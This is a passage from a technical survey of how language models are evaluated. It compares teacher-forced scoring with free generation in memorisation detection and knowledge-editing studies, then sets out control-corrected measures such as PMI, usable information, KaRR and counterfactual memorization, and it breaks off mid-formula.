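Memorised text allows a cleaner comparison between teacher forcing and generation, because only one continuation counts as right and different wording is no excuse. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, wanted to suppress passages that a model repeats from its training data. To find such passages, they used OLMo-7B, a model with a public training corpus, and proceeded in two steps:

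1. They ran the model under teacher forcing on 10 million sentences from the corpus and compared its predictions with the real text in every stretch of 20 tokens. If the best stretch in a sentence had a BLEU score above 0.5, they kept it as a candidate. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four tokens two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They gave the model only the text before each candidate and had it write 20 tokens by greedy decoding. A candidate passed if the result had a BLEU score of at least 0.75 against the real continuation.

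The first step produced 6,831 candidates, and 634 of them (9.3%) passed the second. The model reproduced all 20 tokens for only 336. Other models did worse, with pass rates of 4.2% for OLMo-1B, 4.3% for SmolLM-360M and 5.5% for Llama2-7B, which required searching a substitute corpus.

A BLEU score above 0.5 can require a token accuracy well above 50%. If a model misses three widely spaced tokens out of 20, its BLEU score is about 0.54, so a candidate with widely spaced misses needs 85% of its tokens right to pass. Misses that fall close together lower the score less, and a candidate can pass with the first 11 tokens right and the last 9 wrong. Many candidates therefore had a high token accuracy, even though the model couldn't reproduce them.

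The drop from 6,831 to 634 exaggerates the effect of teacher forcing, because the second step also raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, which some candidates might have failed under teacher forcing too. Other figures are less affected by this change. The median BLEU score of the generated text was 0.148, far below either threshold, and in the median case the model matched only the first two tokens of the original. Since greedy decoding and teacher forcing agree up to the first miss, at least half the candidates must also have had a miss by the third token under teacher forcing.

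The two BLEU scores had a rank correlation of 0.409 across the candidates. Passages that scored higher under teacher forcing tended to score higher in generation, but the relationship was loose. The correlation would probably be higher in a random sample of text, because the candidates had all passed the first threshold and so differed less from each other.

Teacher forcing makes sense as a first filter here, because one pass checks every position in a sentence and generation is needed only for the few thousand candidates. Hakimi and colleagues use the teacher-forced score only as a screen, and edit only passages that the model has reproduced by itself. To find exact reproductions, they could even have skipped the generation step. The 336 passages that the model wrote perfectly should be the ones where it ranked all 20 tokens first under teacher forcing, since the strict score and greedy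 decoding give the same result. The other candidates passed the screen because it gives partial credit.

A model can have very high average token accuracy under teacher forcing and still fail completely to reproduce a long text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of how to compress text so that a language model can reconstruct it, found that a token accuracy of 99% did not guarantee correct reconstruction. Under teacher forcing, the errors were concentrated in the first few positions. When the model generated the text from its own output, those early errors caused nearly 100% of the tokens at later positions to be wrong. Some of these may have been the right words shifted by a position, which a token-by-token comparison also counts as errors.

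## What happened to knowledge-editing results when models had to write their own answers

Papers on knowledge editing often report success rates close to 100%, mostly from teacher-forced tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues tested edited models by having them write their own answers. They edited a model to correct its wrong answers, then asked the same questions again as an ordinary question-answering test would. Across six editing methods on one model, an average of 38.5% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 96.8% under the usual editing test.

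### QAEdit and the headline result

The questions come from QAEdit, a dataset that Yang and colleagues built for this purpose. Of its 19,249 questions, 3,610 come from Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), 11,313 from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 4,326 from SimpleQA. One question in the dataset is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the reference answer "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 marked the subject of each question, which some editing methods need, and wrote a paraphrase of the question.

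Unlike CounterFact, QAEdit uses real facts, so a model may know some of them before editing. Yang and colleagues therefore used only questions that the unedited model answered wrongly. That left 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7B-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7B and 10,467 for Llama-3-8B.

Besides ROME, MEMIT, MEND and WISE, they tested FT-M, which fine-tunes part of the model on the whole target answer, and GRACE, which leaves the weights alone and stores each edit in a lookup table of internal states. Every edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so edits could not interfere with each other. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat on QAEdit:

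| Editor | Usual editing test | Model writes its own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 |
| Average | 0.968 | 0.385 |

Yang and colleagues' abstract gives 96.8% as the previously reported level, which is also the average in the middle column, where the same editors made the same corrections. The drop to 38.5% therefore comes from the change of test, not from harder questions. Results on the older datasets confirm this. Averaged over all three models, success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, compared with 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit.

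The usual test also missed large differences between editing methods. GRACE scored slightly higher than ROME on it, but when the models wrote their own answers, ROME succeeded nearly fifty times as often.

### Changing one part of the test at a time

Yang and colleagues call their test WILD, short for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding". Using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions, they changed the prompt, the source of the preceding tokens, the stopping point and the grading one at a time to separate their effects.

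In the table below, "instruction" means the prompt starts with "Please answer the question" and marks where the answer should go. A natural stop means the model ends the answer itself.

| Prompt | Preceding tokens | Stopping point | Grading | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | Reference | Reference length | Matching tokens | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
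| Question only | Model's own | Reference length | Matching tokens | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| Question only | Model's own | Reference length | Judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Question only | Model's own | Natural stop | Judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| Instruction | Reference | Reference length | Matching tokens | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
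| Instruction | Model's own | Reference length | Matching tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Instruction | Model's own | Reference length | Judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Instruction | Model's own | Natural stop | Judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

Adding the instruction lowers every score even under teacher forcing, although instructions usually help the unedited Llama-3-8B. The usual test repeats the exact prompt used for the edit, so an edit that depends on that wording can still pass.

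GRACE is the method most sensitive to wording. It applies an edit only when the model's internal state is close to the stored one, and the instruction probably changes that state too much. If so, the model answers as if it had not been edited, and the 0.412 is roughly the baseline teacher-forced score for a model without the new fact. The judge accepted only 0.3% of GRACE's answers in the same setting. GRACE also scored 0.366 on paraphrased QAEdit questions and left answers to unrelated questions unchanged, and both results fit this explanation.

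When the prompt is the question alone, making the models continue from their own tokens has little effect, and ROME drops only from 0.985 to 0.967. Teacher forcing raises scores by replacing a model's wrong tokens with the correct ones, and a model just trained to give this answer to this prompt makes few mistakes. With the instruction, the edited models make more mistakes, so teacher forcing raises their scores more. Without it, FT-M falls from 0.937 to 0.800, WISE from 0.838 to 0.592 and GRACE from 0.412 to 0.036.

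Changing the grading lowers the scores less. With the question alone, ROME's answers score 0.967 on matching tokens, 0.954 with the judge and 0.903 on exact match. With the instruction, the scores are about 0.85, 0.78 and 0.78. Exact match at the reference length should equal the strict teacher-forced score, so researchers could have computed the 0.903 and the 0.78 from the same single pass that gave them 0.985 and 0.930. For GRACE with the instruction, the strict score would have been 0.003 instead of 0.412.

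No teacher-forced score, however strict, can measure the effect of letting the model decide where to stop. When the prompt contains only the question, this change lowers ROME's score from 0.954 to 0.478 and FT-M's from 1.0 to 0.202.

#### Which leak did more damage

Averaged over the five editors, removing first the leak of correct tokens and then the leak of answer length lowered the scores by these amounts:

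| Prompt | Using the model's own tokens | Letting the model stop by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Instruction | 0.19 | 0.20 |

When the prompt contained only the question, nearly all the inflation came from leaking the answer's length. With the instruction added, removing the length leak lowered scores more than removing the token leak for every editor except GRACE, by an average of 0.25 compared with 0.15. The two leaks look equal when GRACE is included in the average because its score was already close to zero before the length leak was removed.

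These sizes depend somewhat on the order of the steps. Teacher forcing cannot run past the end of the reference answer, so Yang and colleagues could measure the length leak only after removing the token leak. The two losses also come from different graders. ROME scored 0.556 on Llama-3-8B in the final row but 0.691 in the main results. That gap is too large for chance with 3,000 questions, so some other setting must have differed. Comparisons within the table are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

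### Running on after a correct answer

Most of the drop in scores with the bare question came from what the models wrote after the point where the usual test cuts them off. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another model was asked to name the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. It gave the target answer, "Mary Kom", but added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.

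In most of these failures, the model gives the correct answer and then keeps writing. Greedy decoding produces the same first tokens whether or not the test cuts the output off, so an answer that passes when cut to the reference length but fails when the model stops on its own must have started correctly. When the prompt contains only the question, such answers account for about 48 of the 52 points that ROME lost.

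The likely cause is how the editors were trained. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, points out that earlier code left the end marker out of the target answers. Editing made "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" very probable but didn't train the model to stop there. The effect of the instruction also fits this explanation. It made FT-M worse at recalling the answer (1.000 to 0.751 at the reference length) but much better at stopping after it, so its final score rose from 0.202 to 0.528.

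Some continuations do suggest that the edit went wrong. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, print the output of a model that had to describe the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, as an "endangered species". The model kept repeating the phrase but sometimes replaced it with "Data Deficient species", a different conservation status. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes an edited model that first uses the new fact, then takes it back and answers from the old one. Cutting the output off early would hide that the old fact had survived.

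The judge's instructions blur this distinction. They require an answer to contain the important information and not contradict the reference, but they also list an answer repeated four times as an example of an incorrect one. The judge should therefore reject the repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", although every word of it is right, and accept the sentence about Mary Kom. Yang and colleagues don't report how many failures were pure repetition, so it is unclear how much of ROME's drop from 0.954 to 0.478 depends on this rule. Endless repetition is a real fault in a model that people have to use, but it is weak evidence that the weights lack the edited fact.

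A later comparison also suggests that text after the answer affects whether an edit is judged successful. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ZsRE facts and scored the same edits in three ways. Among the editing methods, AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that confines its changes to directions that should not affect stored knowledge, RLEdit trains a second network to predict the changes, and UltraEdit computes them directly with linear algebra.

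| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match, model's own tokens | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

Gu and colleagues label the first column exact match with teacher forcing, but it is probably the usual average over tokens. A score that required every token to be correct should agree with the second column.

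A judge normally accepts more answers than exact match because it allows other wordings. This holds for the unedited model and AlphaEdit, but RLEdit's score from the judge is almost 14 points lower than its exact-match score. Gu and colleagues argue that judging is biased when the target has fewer than five tokens and the output can run to 512. A judge that reads hundreds of extra tokens has many more chances to find a fault. The prompts may also have differed, since the judged answers used the instruction template from WILD. The 14-point gap may therefore partly reflect edits that depend on the wording of the question.

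### When the edit itself makes the answer likely

Having a model write its own answer removes the leaks, but it doesn't show that the model linked the new answer to the right fact. An edit can make the new answer so likely that the model also gives it to questions it doesn't fit. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) call this "editing overfit" in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*.

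Their running example is an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model may answer "Steve Jobs" instead of naming a college. They built a benchmark called EVOKE to measure how common this error is. Two of its tasks check whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question and to a paraphrase. The other four use questions that resemble the edited one but have a different correct answer.

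For these questions, they measured the average probability of the new answer, which should be close to zero. The results for GPT-J are below. "Fine-tuning" means training on the new fact with no limit on how much the weights can change.

| Question | Example | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs a second step | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27% | 42.51% | 3.94% | 41.03% | 25.80% |
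| Same subject, different relation | When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63% | 37.5% | 12.09% | 54.15% | 33.45% |
| Same relation, different subject | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31% | 56.46% | 13.33% | 2.51% | 0.95% |
| Different subject, after a statement of the new fact | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 4.60% | 77.43% | 36.31% | 26.13% | 18.30% |

ROME and MEMIT mostly tie the new answer to the subject's name. After a ROME edit, the name "Microsoft" makes "Steve Jobs" a likely answer whatever the question asks about the company. Questions about Amazon are nearly unaffected, so the bias still depends on which subject the question names. Fine-tuning comes closer to a query-independent bias because it also makes the new answer likely for other subjects. But the questions about other subjects ask about the same relation as the edited one, so EVOKE doesn't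 show what would happen after a question on a completely different topic.

On questions that need a second step, ROME also raised the probability of the correct answer, from 5.20% to 17.96%. The model could sometimes use the new fact, but the edit often made the new answer itself, such as "Steve Jobs", more probable than the correct one. The correct answer was the more probable of the two for 94% of these questions before the edit, and for only 35% afterwards.

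Edit success cannot reveal overfitting, whether the model is teacher-forced or writes its own answer. A model that outputs "Steve Jobs" whenever the prompt contains "Microsoft" gets a perfect score both ways. Paraphrases don't help much, because the same answer is still correct. The test has to include questions for which the new answer is wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) creates such questions with negation. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model has to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" would be a mistake.

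Zhang, Ye and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards the editor for making the new answer likely after one prompt and for little else. Training on paraphrases of the edited fact made most of the overfitting worse, probably because it strengthened the same link. Training on other facts about the same subject helped. Their own method also helped, by making the edited model process the question more like an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. When they added this method to ROME, its figure for different questions about the same subject fell from 54.15% to 10.18%, while its success on paraphrases fell only from 99.27% to 96.27%.

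### How editing research responded

Once EasyEdit offered both kinds of test, switching took little work, and several papers used the new test for their main results. Yang, Tang and colleagues measure edit success with WILD throughout. Ikram and colleagues also use WILD, with and without the instruction. They report teacher-forced scores in an appendix, only for completeness, and write that they do not expect those scores to carry over to real use. By October 2026, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* was grading edited models' actual outputs from 0 to 5, with a judge instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

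Teacher-forced accuracy has remained common. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) still describes teacher forcing as the predominant test. Xiaojie Gu and colleagues name AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit among the work that relies on it; Gu is also the first author of the UltraEdit paper. In an online progress report, Yao, Chen and colleagues note that AlphaEdit reached 91.13% on paraphrased questions, but that what the edited model writes in practice "remains unsatisfactory".

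Jung and colleagues report both scores, which shows how large the remaining gap is. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one fact at a time and tested it after the last edit. Their method, GLIME, combines the edits with training on examples of good and bad responses and rehearses earlier edits.

| Editor | MQuAKE, teacher forcing | MQuAKE, own answer | ZsRE, teacher forcing | ZsRE, own answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
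| GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 | 0.915 | 0.670 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 | 0.882 | 0.538 |
| WISE | 0.479 | 0.193 | 0.379 | 0.073 |
| GRACE | 0.310 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.021 |

Under teacher forcing, GLIME is barely ahead of AlphaEdit. When the models write their own answers, its lead grows to 23 points on MQuAKE and 13 on ZsRE. Researchers who compare methods only by teacher-forced accuracy could easily miss improvements of this size. However, some of the weakest editors scored slightly higher when the models wrote their own answers than under teacher forcing, possibly because Jung and colleagues graded those answers by matching strings.

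### Whether any editor holds up

Making many edits to the same model is harder than making each edit to a fresh copy. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections to the same model, one after another, and applied WILD, FT-M averaged 40.5% over the three models and the other editors about 3%. Teacher forcing did not hide ROME's failure. The accumulated edits had damaged the models so badly that ROME scored between 3% and 11% even on the old teacher-forced test. But WISE still scored between 53% and 80% on that test, and only between 6% and 20% on WILD.

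Yang, Tang and colleagues found that much of the problem came from how researchers had applied fine-tuning. Editing code usually trained the model on one fact until it was learned and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts several times. Switching to repeated passes alone raised FT-M's success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.3% to 99.7% on one dataset and from 80.0% to 99.9% on the other.

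The full method, LocFT-BF, also trains on small batches and changes only a chosen part of the model. After 3,000 edits, it scored between 98.9% and 99.7% on WILD for all three models and datasets tested. It reached 99.8% after 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter model. Near-perfect editing results are therefore possible without teacher forcing. Success was lower on paraphrased ZsRE questions, between 50% and 76%.

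Ikram and colleagues could not reproduce these scores. They also made 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used WILD, but their figure for LocFT-BF is about 30 points lower. Their own editor, CrispEdit, avoids weight changes that would strongly affect the model's other abilities. CrispEdit-Seq is a version for edits that arrive in batches over time.

| Editor | Yang, Tang and colleagues | Ikram and colleagues, instruction | Ikram and colleagues, question only |
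| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 69.5% | 25.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 70.1% | 48.1% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CrispEdit | not tested | 80.5% | 57.4% |
| CrispEdit-Seq | not tested | 71.1% | 72.8% |

The end marker may explain part of the difference. Yang, Tang and colleagues added it to the target answers for every editor they tested, whereas Ikram and colleagues used the code and settings in EasyEdit. In the retest, LocFT-BF also does far better with the instruction than without it. FT-M showed much the same pattern in the original WILD experiments, where stopping was the main problem. But the two groups also chose batch sizes differently, and neither tested the same editor with and without the marker. Each group found its own method best, as usually happens in this literature, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence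 than either group's results.

Larger numbers of edits remain difficult for most methods. Ikram and colleagues report that LocFT-BF dropped sharply between 3,000 and 10,000 edits, which conflicts with the results at 100,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined in the long run, though some lasted longer than others.

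Gu and colleagues raise a further doubt about edits that pass. They asked edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. One model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked directly, but chose the old answer, "New Gods", from the list. All three editors did considerably worse on this test than their scores on the usual measures would suggest. Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits change what a model writes without replacing what it had stored. The list may contribute to the result, since it shows the model the old answer and uses a format that the edit never covered. A failure could then mean that the new fact is tied to one kind of prompt, as with GRACE, rather than that the model would normally use the old fact.

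## Correcting for what the model would predict without the fact

Much of a teacher-forced score comes from tokens that the model would have predicted whether or not it knew the fact. Researchers can estimate that part by scoring the same answer in a control context, where knowing the fact doesn't help, and subtracting the result. The corrected score still doesn't require generated text or a judge, but what it measures depends heavily on the choice of control.

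### The same answer after a different question

The simplest control changes the question but feeds in the same reference answer tokens. Let $A(q)$ be the token accuracy after the real question and $A(q')$ the accuracy after a control question. The corrected score is $A(q) - A(q')$. The control question can be just a lead-in such as "Answer:", or it can ask the same thing about another subject. Liu and colleagues used no such control when they scored facts that the model did not know.

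Suppose a model has learned that Watts Humphrey works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The table gives made-up probabilities for each token of the answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" after each of three questions. The gain is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, so a gain of one bit means the probability doubles.

| Token | Humphrey question | Another academic | "Answer:" | Gain over other academic | Gain over "Answer:" |
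| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 4.91 bits | 9.23 bits |
| Institute | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 bits | 0.41 bits |
| of | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Technology | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Whole answer | 0.547 | 0.017 | 0.0007 | 4.97 bits | 9.67 bits |

The first token accounts for 99% of the gain over the control question about the other academic and 95% of the gain over the "Answer:" control. It can also account for the whole gain in token accuracy. If "Massachusetts" ranks first only after the Humphrey question, and the other three tokens rank first after all three prompts, the model scores 1 on the Humphrey question and 0.75 on either control, and the difference of 0.25 comes entirely from the first token. A model that would have answered "Harvard" scores 0.75 on all three prompts, so its corrected score is 0.

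The correction shrinks the scale for long answers, however. If a model gets the first token right with probability $a$ after the real question and $a_0$ after the control, and later tokens are equally easy both times, then

$$A(q) - A(q') = \frac{a - a_0}{n}$$

Subtracting the control's score cancels the credit for later tokens, but the difference is still divided by $n$, so learning a fact can add at most 0.25 to the score of a four-token answer and 0.1 to that of a ten-token one. Dividing the difference by $1 - A(q')$, the most the score could rise above the control, corrects for this and gives the example about Humphrey's employer a score of 1. This works better for averages over many questions than for single answers, where the control may already score 1, which makes the divisor zero.

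Swapping the subject has its own risk, since another academic may also work at MIT. Using several other subjects makes such accidents matter less.

The negated questions in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* are also a control. The paper runs the reverse test too, editing in a negated statement and asking the plain question. An edit that conveyed the meaning should score very low on both tests. Language models often handle "not" badly, so a model may fail this control even if it has learned the fact.

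### What a question without its subject can score

Another control removes the subject and keeps the rest of the question. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) replaced the subject in LAMA's fill-in-the-gap sentences with a meaningless token. BERT-base then gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% in the sentence about religious affiliation. The researchers also calculated what a model would score by always giving the answer that was most probable without the subject.

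They compared LAMA's handwritten prompts with three alternatives: LPAQA's mined and paraphrased wordings, AutoPrompt's automatically chosen tokens, and OptiPrompt's tuned vectors, which take the place of words. In all cases, the model chose among candidates of the right type. Subtracting the score without the subject gives the last column:

| Prompts | BERT-base on LAMA | Always the preferred answer | Difference |
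| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 37.1% | 5.2% | 31.9 |
| LPAQA | 38.1% | 6.4% | 31.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 13.5% | 30.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4% | 16.5% | 32.9 |

Subtracting what a constant answer would get right cuts OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten prompts from 12 points to one. This may overcorrect, because BERT probably knows some of those facts. But OptiPrompt's lead is only 3.1 points on the dataset with evenly spread answers, where always giving the preferred answer scores under 2%. Removing revealing names from LAMA hardly changes the constant answer's score, so it does not correct the bias toward a preferred answer.

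Xu and colleagues also correct individual predictions. They take the model's final internal representation for the full sentence, subtract the one for the sentence without its subject, and read the prediction from the difference. This changes BERT's answer about the religion of Albanians from "Christian" to "Muslim". The corrected answer suggests that BERT had some information about Albanians, but its own output is still "Christian".

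### Pointwise mutual information

The gain in bits for a whole answer has a standard name in information theory when the control has no question at all. It is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(q, y) = \log p(y \mid q) - \log p(y)$$

The gain in an answer's log-probability from knowing the fact equals the sum of the gains at each token, by the chain rule, so a stock phrase adds almost nothing however long it is. Unlike the difference in token accuracy, this gain does not shrink as answers get longer.

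The difficulty is $p(y)$. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of it "vary wildly", because GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn to give probabilities for fragments without any context. They therefore replaced it with the probability after the lead-in from their empty-question test, such as "because" for questions about causes:

$$\mathrm{PMI_{DC}}(q, y) = \log p(y \mid q) - \log p(y \mid \text{lead-in})$$

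DC stands for "domain conditional". Holtzman and colleagues chose the option with the highest value on 16 multiple-choice tasks. This method was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the tasks, depending on the model's size. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy over choosing the most probable option from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA.

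On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that its right answers are often stock phrases, which are likely even without the question. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*: an answer that fits many questions gets a lower score. This matters for facts because some true answers are common. If a model gives "London" a probability of 0.2 as anyone's birthplace, then even complete certainty about a particular Londoner's birthplace gains only 2.3 bits, less than half the gain for Humphrey's employer at a probability of 0.55.

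Results also depend on the lead-in. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the original GPT-3 paper used a similar correction with "Answer:" or "A:" and found an improvement on only 5 of 17 datasets. Holtzman and colleagues used some different datasets, so the lead-in may not fully explain why their results differed. In the Humphrey example, however, replacing another academic's name with a bare "Answer:" nearly doubled the gain without any change in the model's knowledge. With a chat model, an empty question may prompt a greeting or a request for more information, which would make almost any factual answer look like a large gain.

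Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three datasets and found that $\mathrm{PMI_{DC}}$ improves accuracy when the prompt does not list the options. It generally lowers accuracy for models that do better when they see the options. They expected $\mathrm{PMI_{DC}}$ to become less useful as instruction-tuned models spread. These concerns apply to choosing among options, and are less of an objection to using the gain to measure how much the question contributed.

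### Usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, avoid the choice of lead-in by training the control. They fine-tune one copy of a model on inputs and answers, and a second copy on the same answers with an empty input. If $g'$ is the first copy and $g$ the second, the pointwise information for an input $x$ and answer $y$ is

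$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

The formula has the same form as PMI, but the second model has been trained on empty inputs and has learned how often each answer occurs in the dataset. The average over the dataset is called the usable information. It differs from ordinary mutual information, which would stay the same if someone encrypted the questions, even though a model that cannot decrypt them could use none of that information.

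Ethayarajh and colleagues worked mainly with classification. On three datasets with two or three possible labels, BERT's predictions began to go wrong below about 0.5 bits, a threshold that would make little sense for questions with thousands of possible answers. Their method of splitting up the input is more relevant here. Using it on a hate-speech dataset, they found that 50 potentially offensive words carried most of the information BERT could use. A researcher could likewise train a model on subjects' names alone to see how much of the information about birthplaces comes from the names.

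Fine-tuning reduces errors caused by wording, because both copies learn the style of the reference answers and no longer miss the first token by starting with "The". But the first copy can also learn shortcuts from its training questions, such as which names go with which countries. The result then measures what the model can do after training, which may be more than it could do before.

### KaRR: changing the subject and the relation separately

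A question about a fact contains both a subject and a relation, and a model can guess from either. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, therefore use two controls. Their measure, KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), adapts a statistic from medicine that compares how often something happens in people with and without an exposure. For subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$, the two ratios are

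$$\mathrm{KaRR}_r = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KaRR}_s = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}$$

Take the fact that Shakespeare was a playwright. The first ratio compares the probability of "playwright" after "William Shakespeare worked as a" with its average after sentences about Shakespeare that express other relations, such as "Shakespeare married a". The second keeps the relation and changes the subject, as in "Dante worked as a". KaRR is the geometric mean of the two:

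$$\mathrm{KaRR} = \sqrt{\mathrm{KaRR}_r \cdot \mathrm{KaRR}_s}$$

$P(o \mid s, r)$ adds up the probabilities of all the object's known names, so "dramatist" counts along with "playwright". It also combines different names for the subject ("Swan of Avon") and different phrasings of the relation. Dong and colleagues collected about 1.4 million alternative names and 3,488 sentence patterns for 600 relations. Adding up the competing names counters surface form competition. $\mathrm{PMI_{DC}}$, which Holtzman and colleagues designed for the same problem, instead adjusts for how likely each string is without the question.

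Suppose a model gives "playwright" 0.22 and "dramatist" 0.08, for a total of 0.30. If the average over other relations is 0.01 and the average over other subjects is 0.02, the ratios are 30 and 15, and KaRR is about 21. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known above 22, so this fact falls just short. They chose that threshold to make the share of known facts for GPT-2 XL match the share that people found in a sample of 200. To save computation, they estimate each average from four sampled subjects or relations. With fewer than four, the scores agreed poorly with human judgement.

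#### Agreement with people, and a test on false facts

To check KaRR, Dong and colleagues had annotators write 4,140 prompts for 410 facts and other annotators judge GPT-2 XL's responses. They compared KaRR with the standard LAMA test, with ParaRel (which also requires consistent answers to paraphrases), and with the average probability of the answer over several prompts. The average used the same names and sentence patterns as KaRR but did not correct for what the model would predict without the fact.

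They also made false facts from 100 sampled facts for each of 14 relations, replacing the right object with a wrong one that GPT-2 XL often predicts when given no subject. The last column is calculated from the gap they report between false and real facts.

| Test | Kendall's τ with human ratings | False facts accepted | Real facts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA, top answer | 0.17 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
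| LAMA, top ten answers | 0.08 | 64.3% | 17.0% |
| ParaRel | 0.22 | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Average probability | 0.32 | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 1.9% | 16.9% |

LAMA's top-answer test accepted false facts as often as real ones. KaRR accepted nearly nine real facts for every false one. Averaging probabilities accepted even fewer false facts than KaRR, but also fewer than half as many real ones.

Its correlation of 0.32 suggests that much of KaRR's advantage over LAMA comes from using many names and prompts. The two controls account for at most the rise from 0.32 to 0.43, and even at 0.43 KaRR still disagrees with people a good deal. Dong and colleagues also report that KaRR caught 95% of the facts that people judged unknown. That figure alone is weak evidence that KaRR is accurate, because a test that classed every fact as unknown would catch all of them.

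Because KaRR is a geometric mean, a large relation ratio can make up for a small subject ratio, a weakness that the test on GPT-2 XL may not reveal. If the relation makes an answer 500 times as likely and the subject makes no difference, KaRR is $\sqrt{500 \times 1} \approx 22.4$, and the fact counts as known. A large relation ratio is easy to get, because "worked as a" makes any profession more likely. In the detailed results for WizardLM-13B, 50.2% of facts pass on the relation ratio alone and only 1.1% on the subject ratio, yet 16.9% pass on KaRR. For GPT-2 XL the figures are closer together, at 30.4% on the relation ratio, 12.1% on the subject ratio and 12.3% on KaRR. Requiring both ratios to pass would be a stricter test.

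The false facts also use only answers that are frequent for the relation. Testing whether a model guesses from the name would require false facts such as "Daniel Ceccaldi's native language is Italian", which sound right because of the name.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the fact

All these controls approximate a model without the fact by changing the input. A more direct approach trains such a model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorization of a text $x$ as

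$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(f_S, x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\left[M(f_S, x)\right]$$

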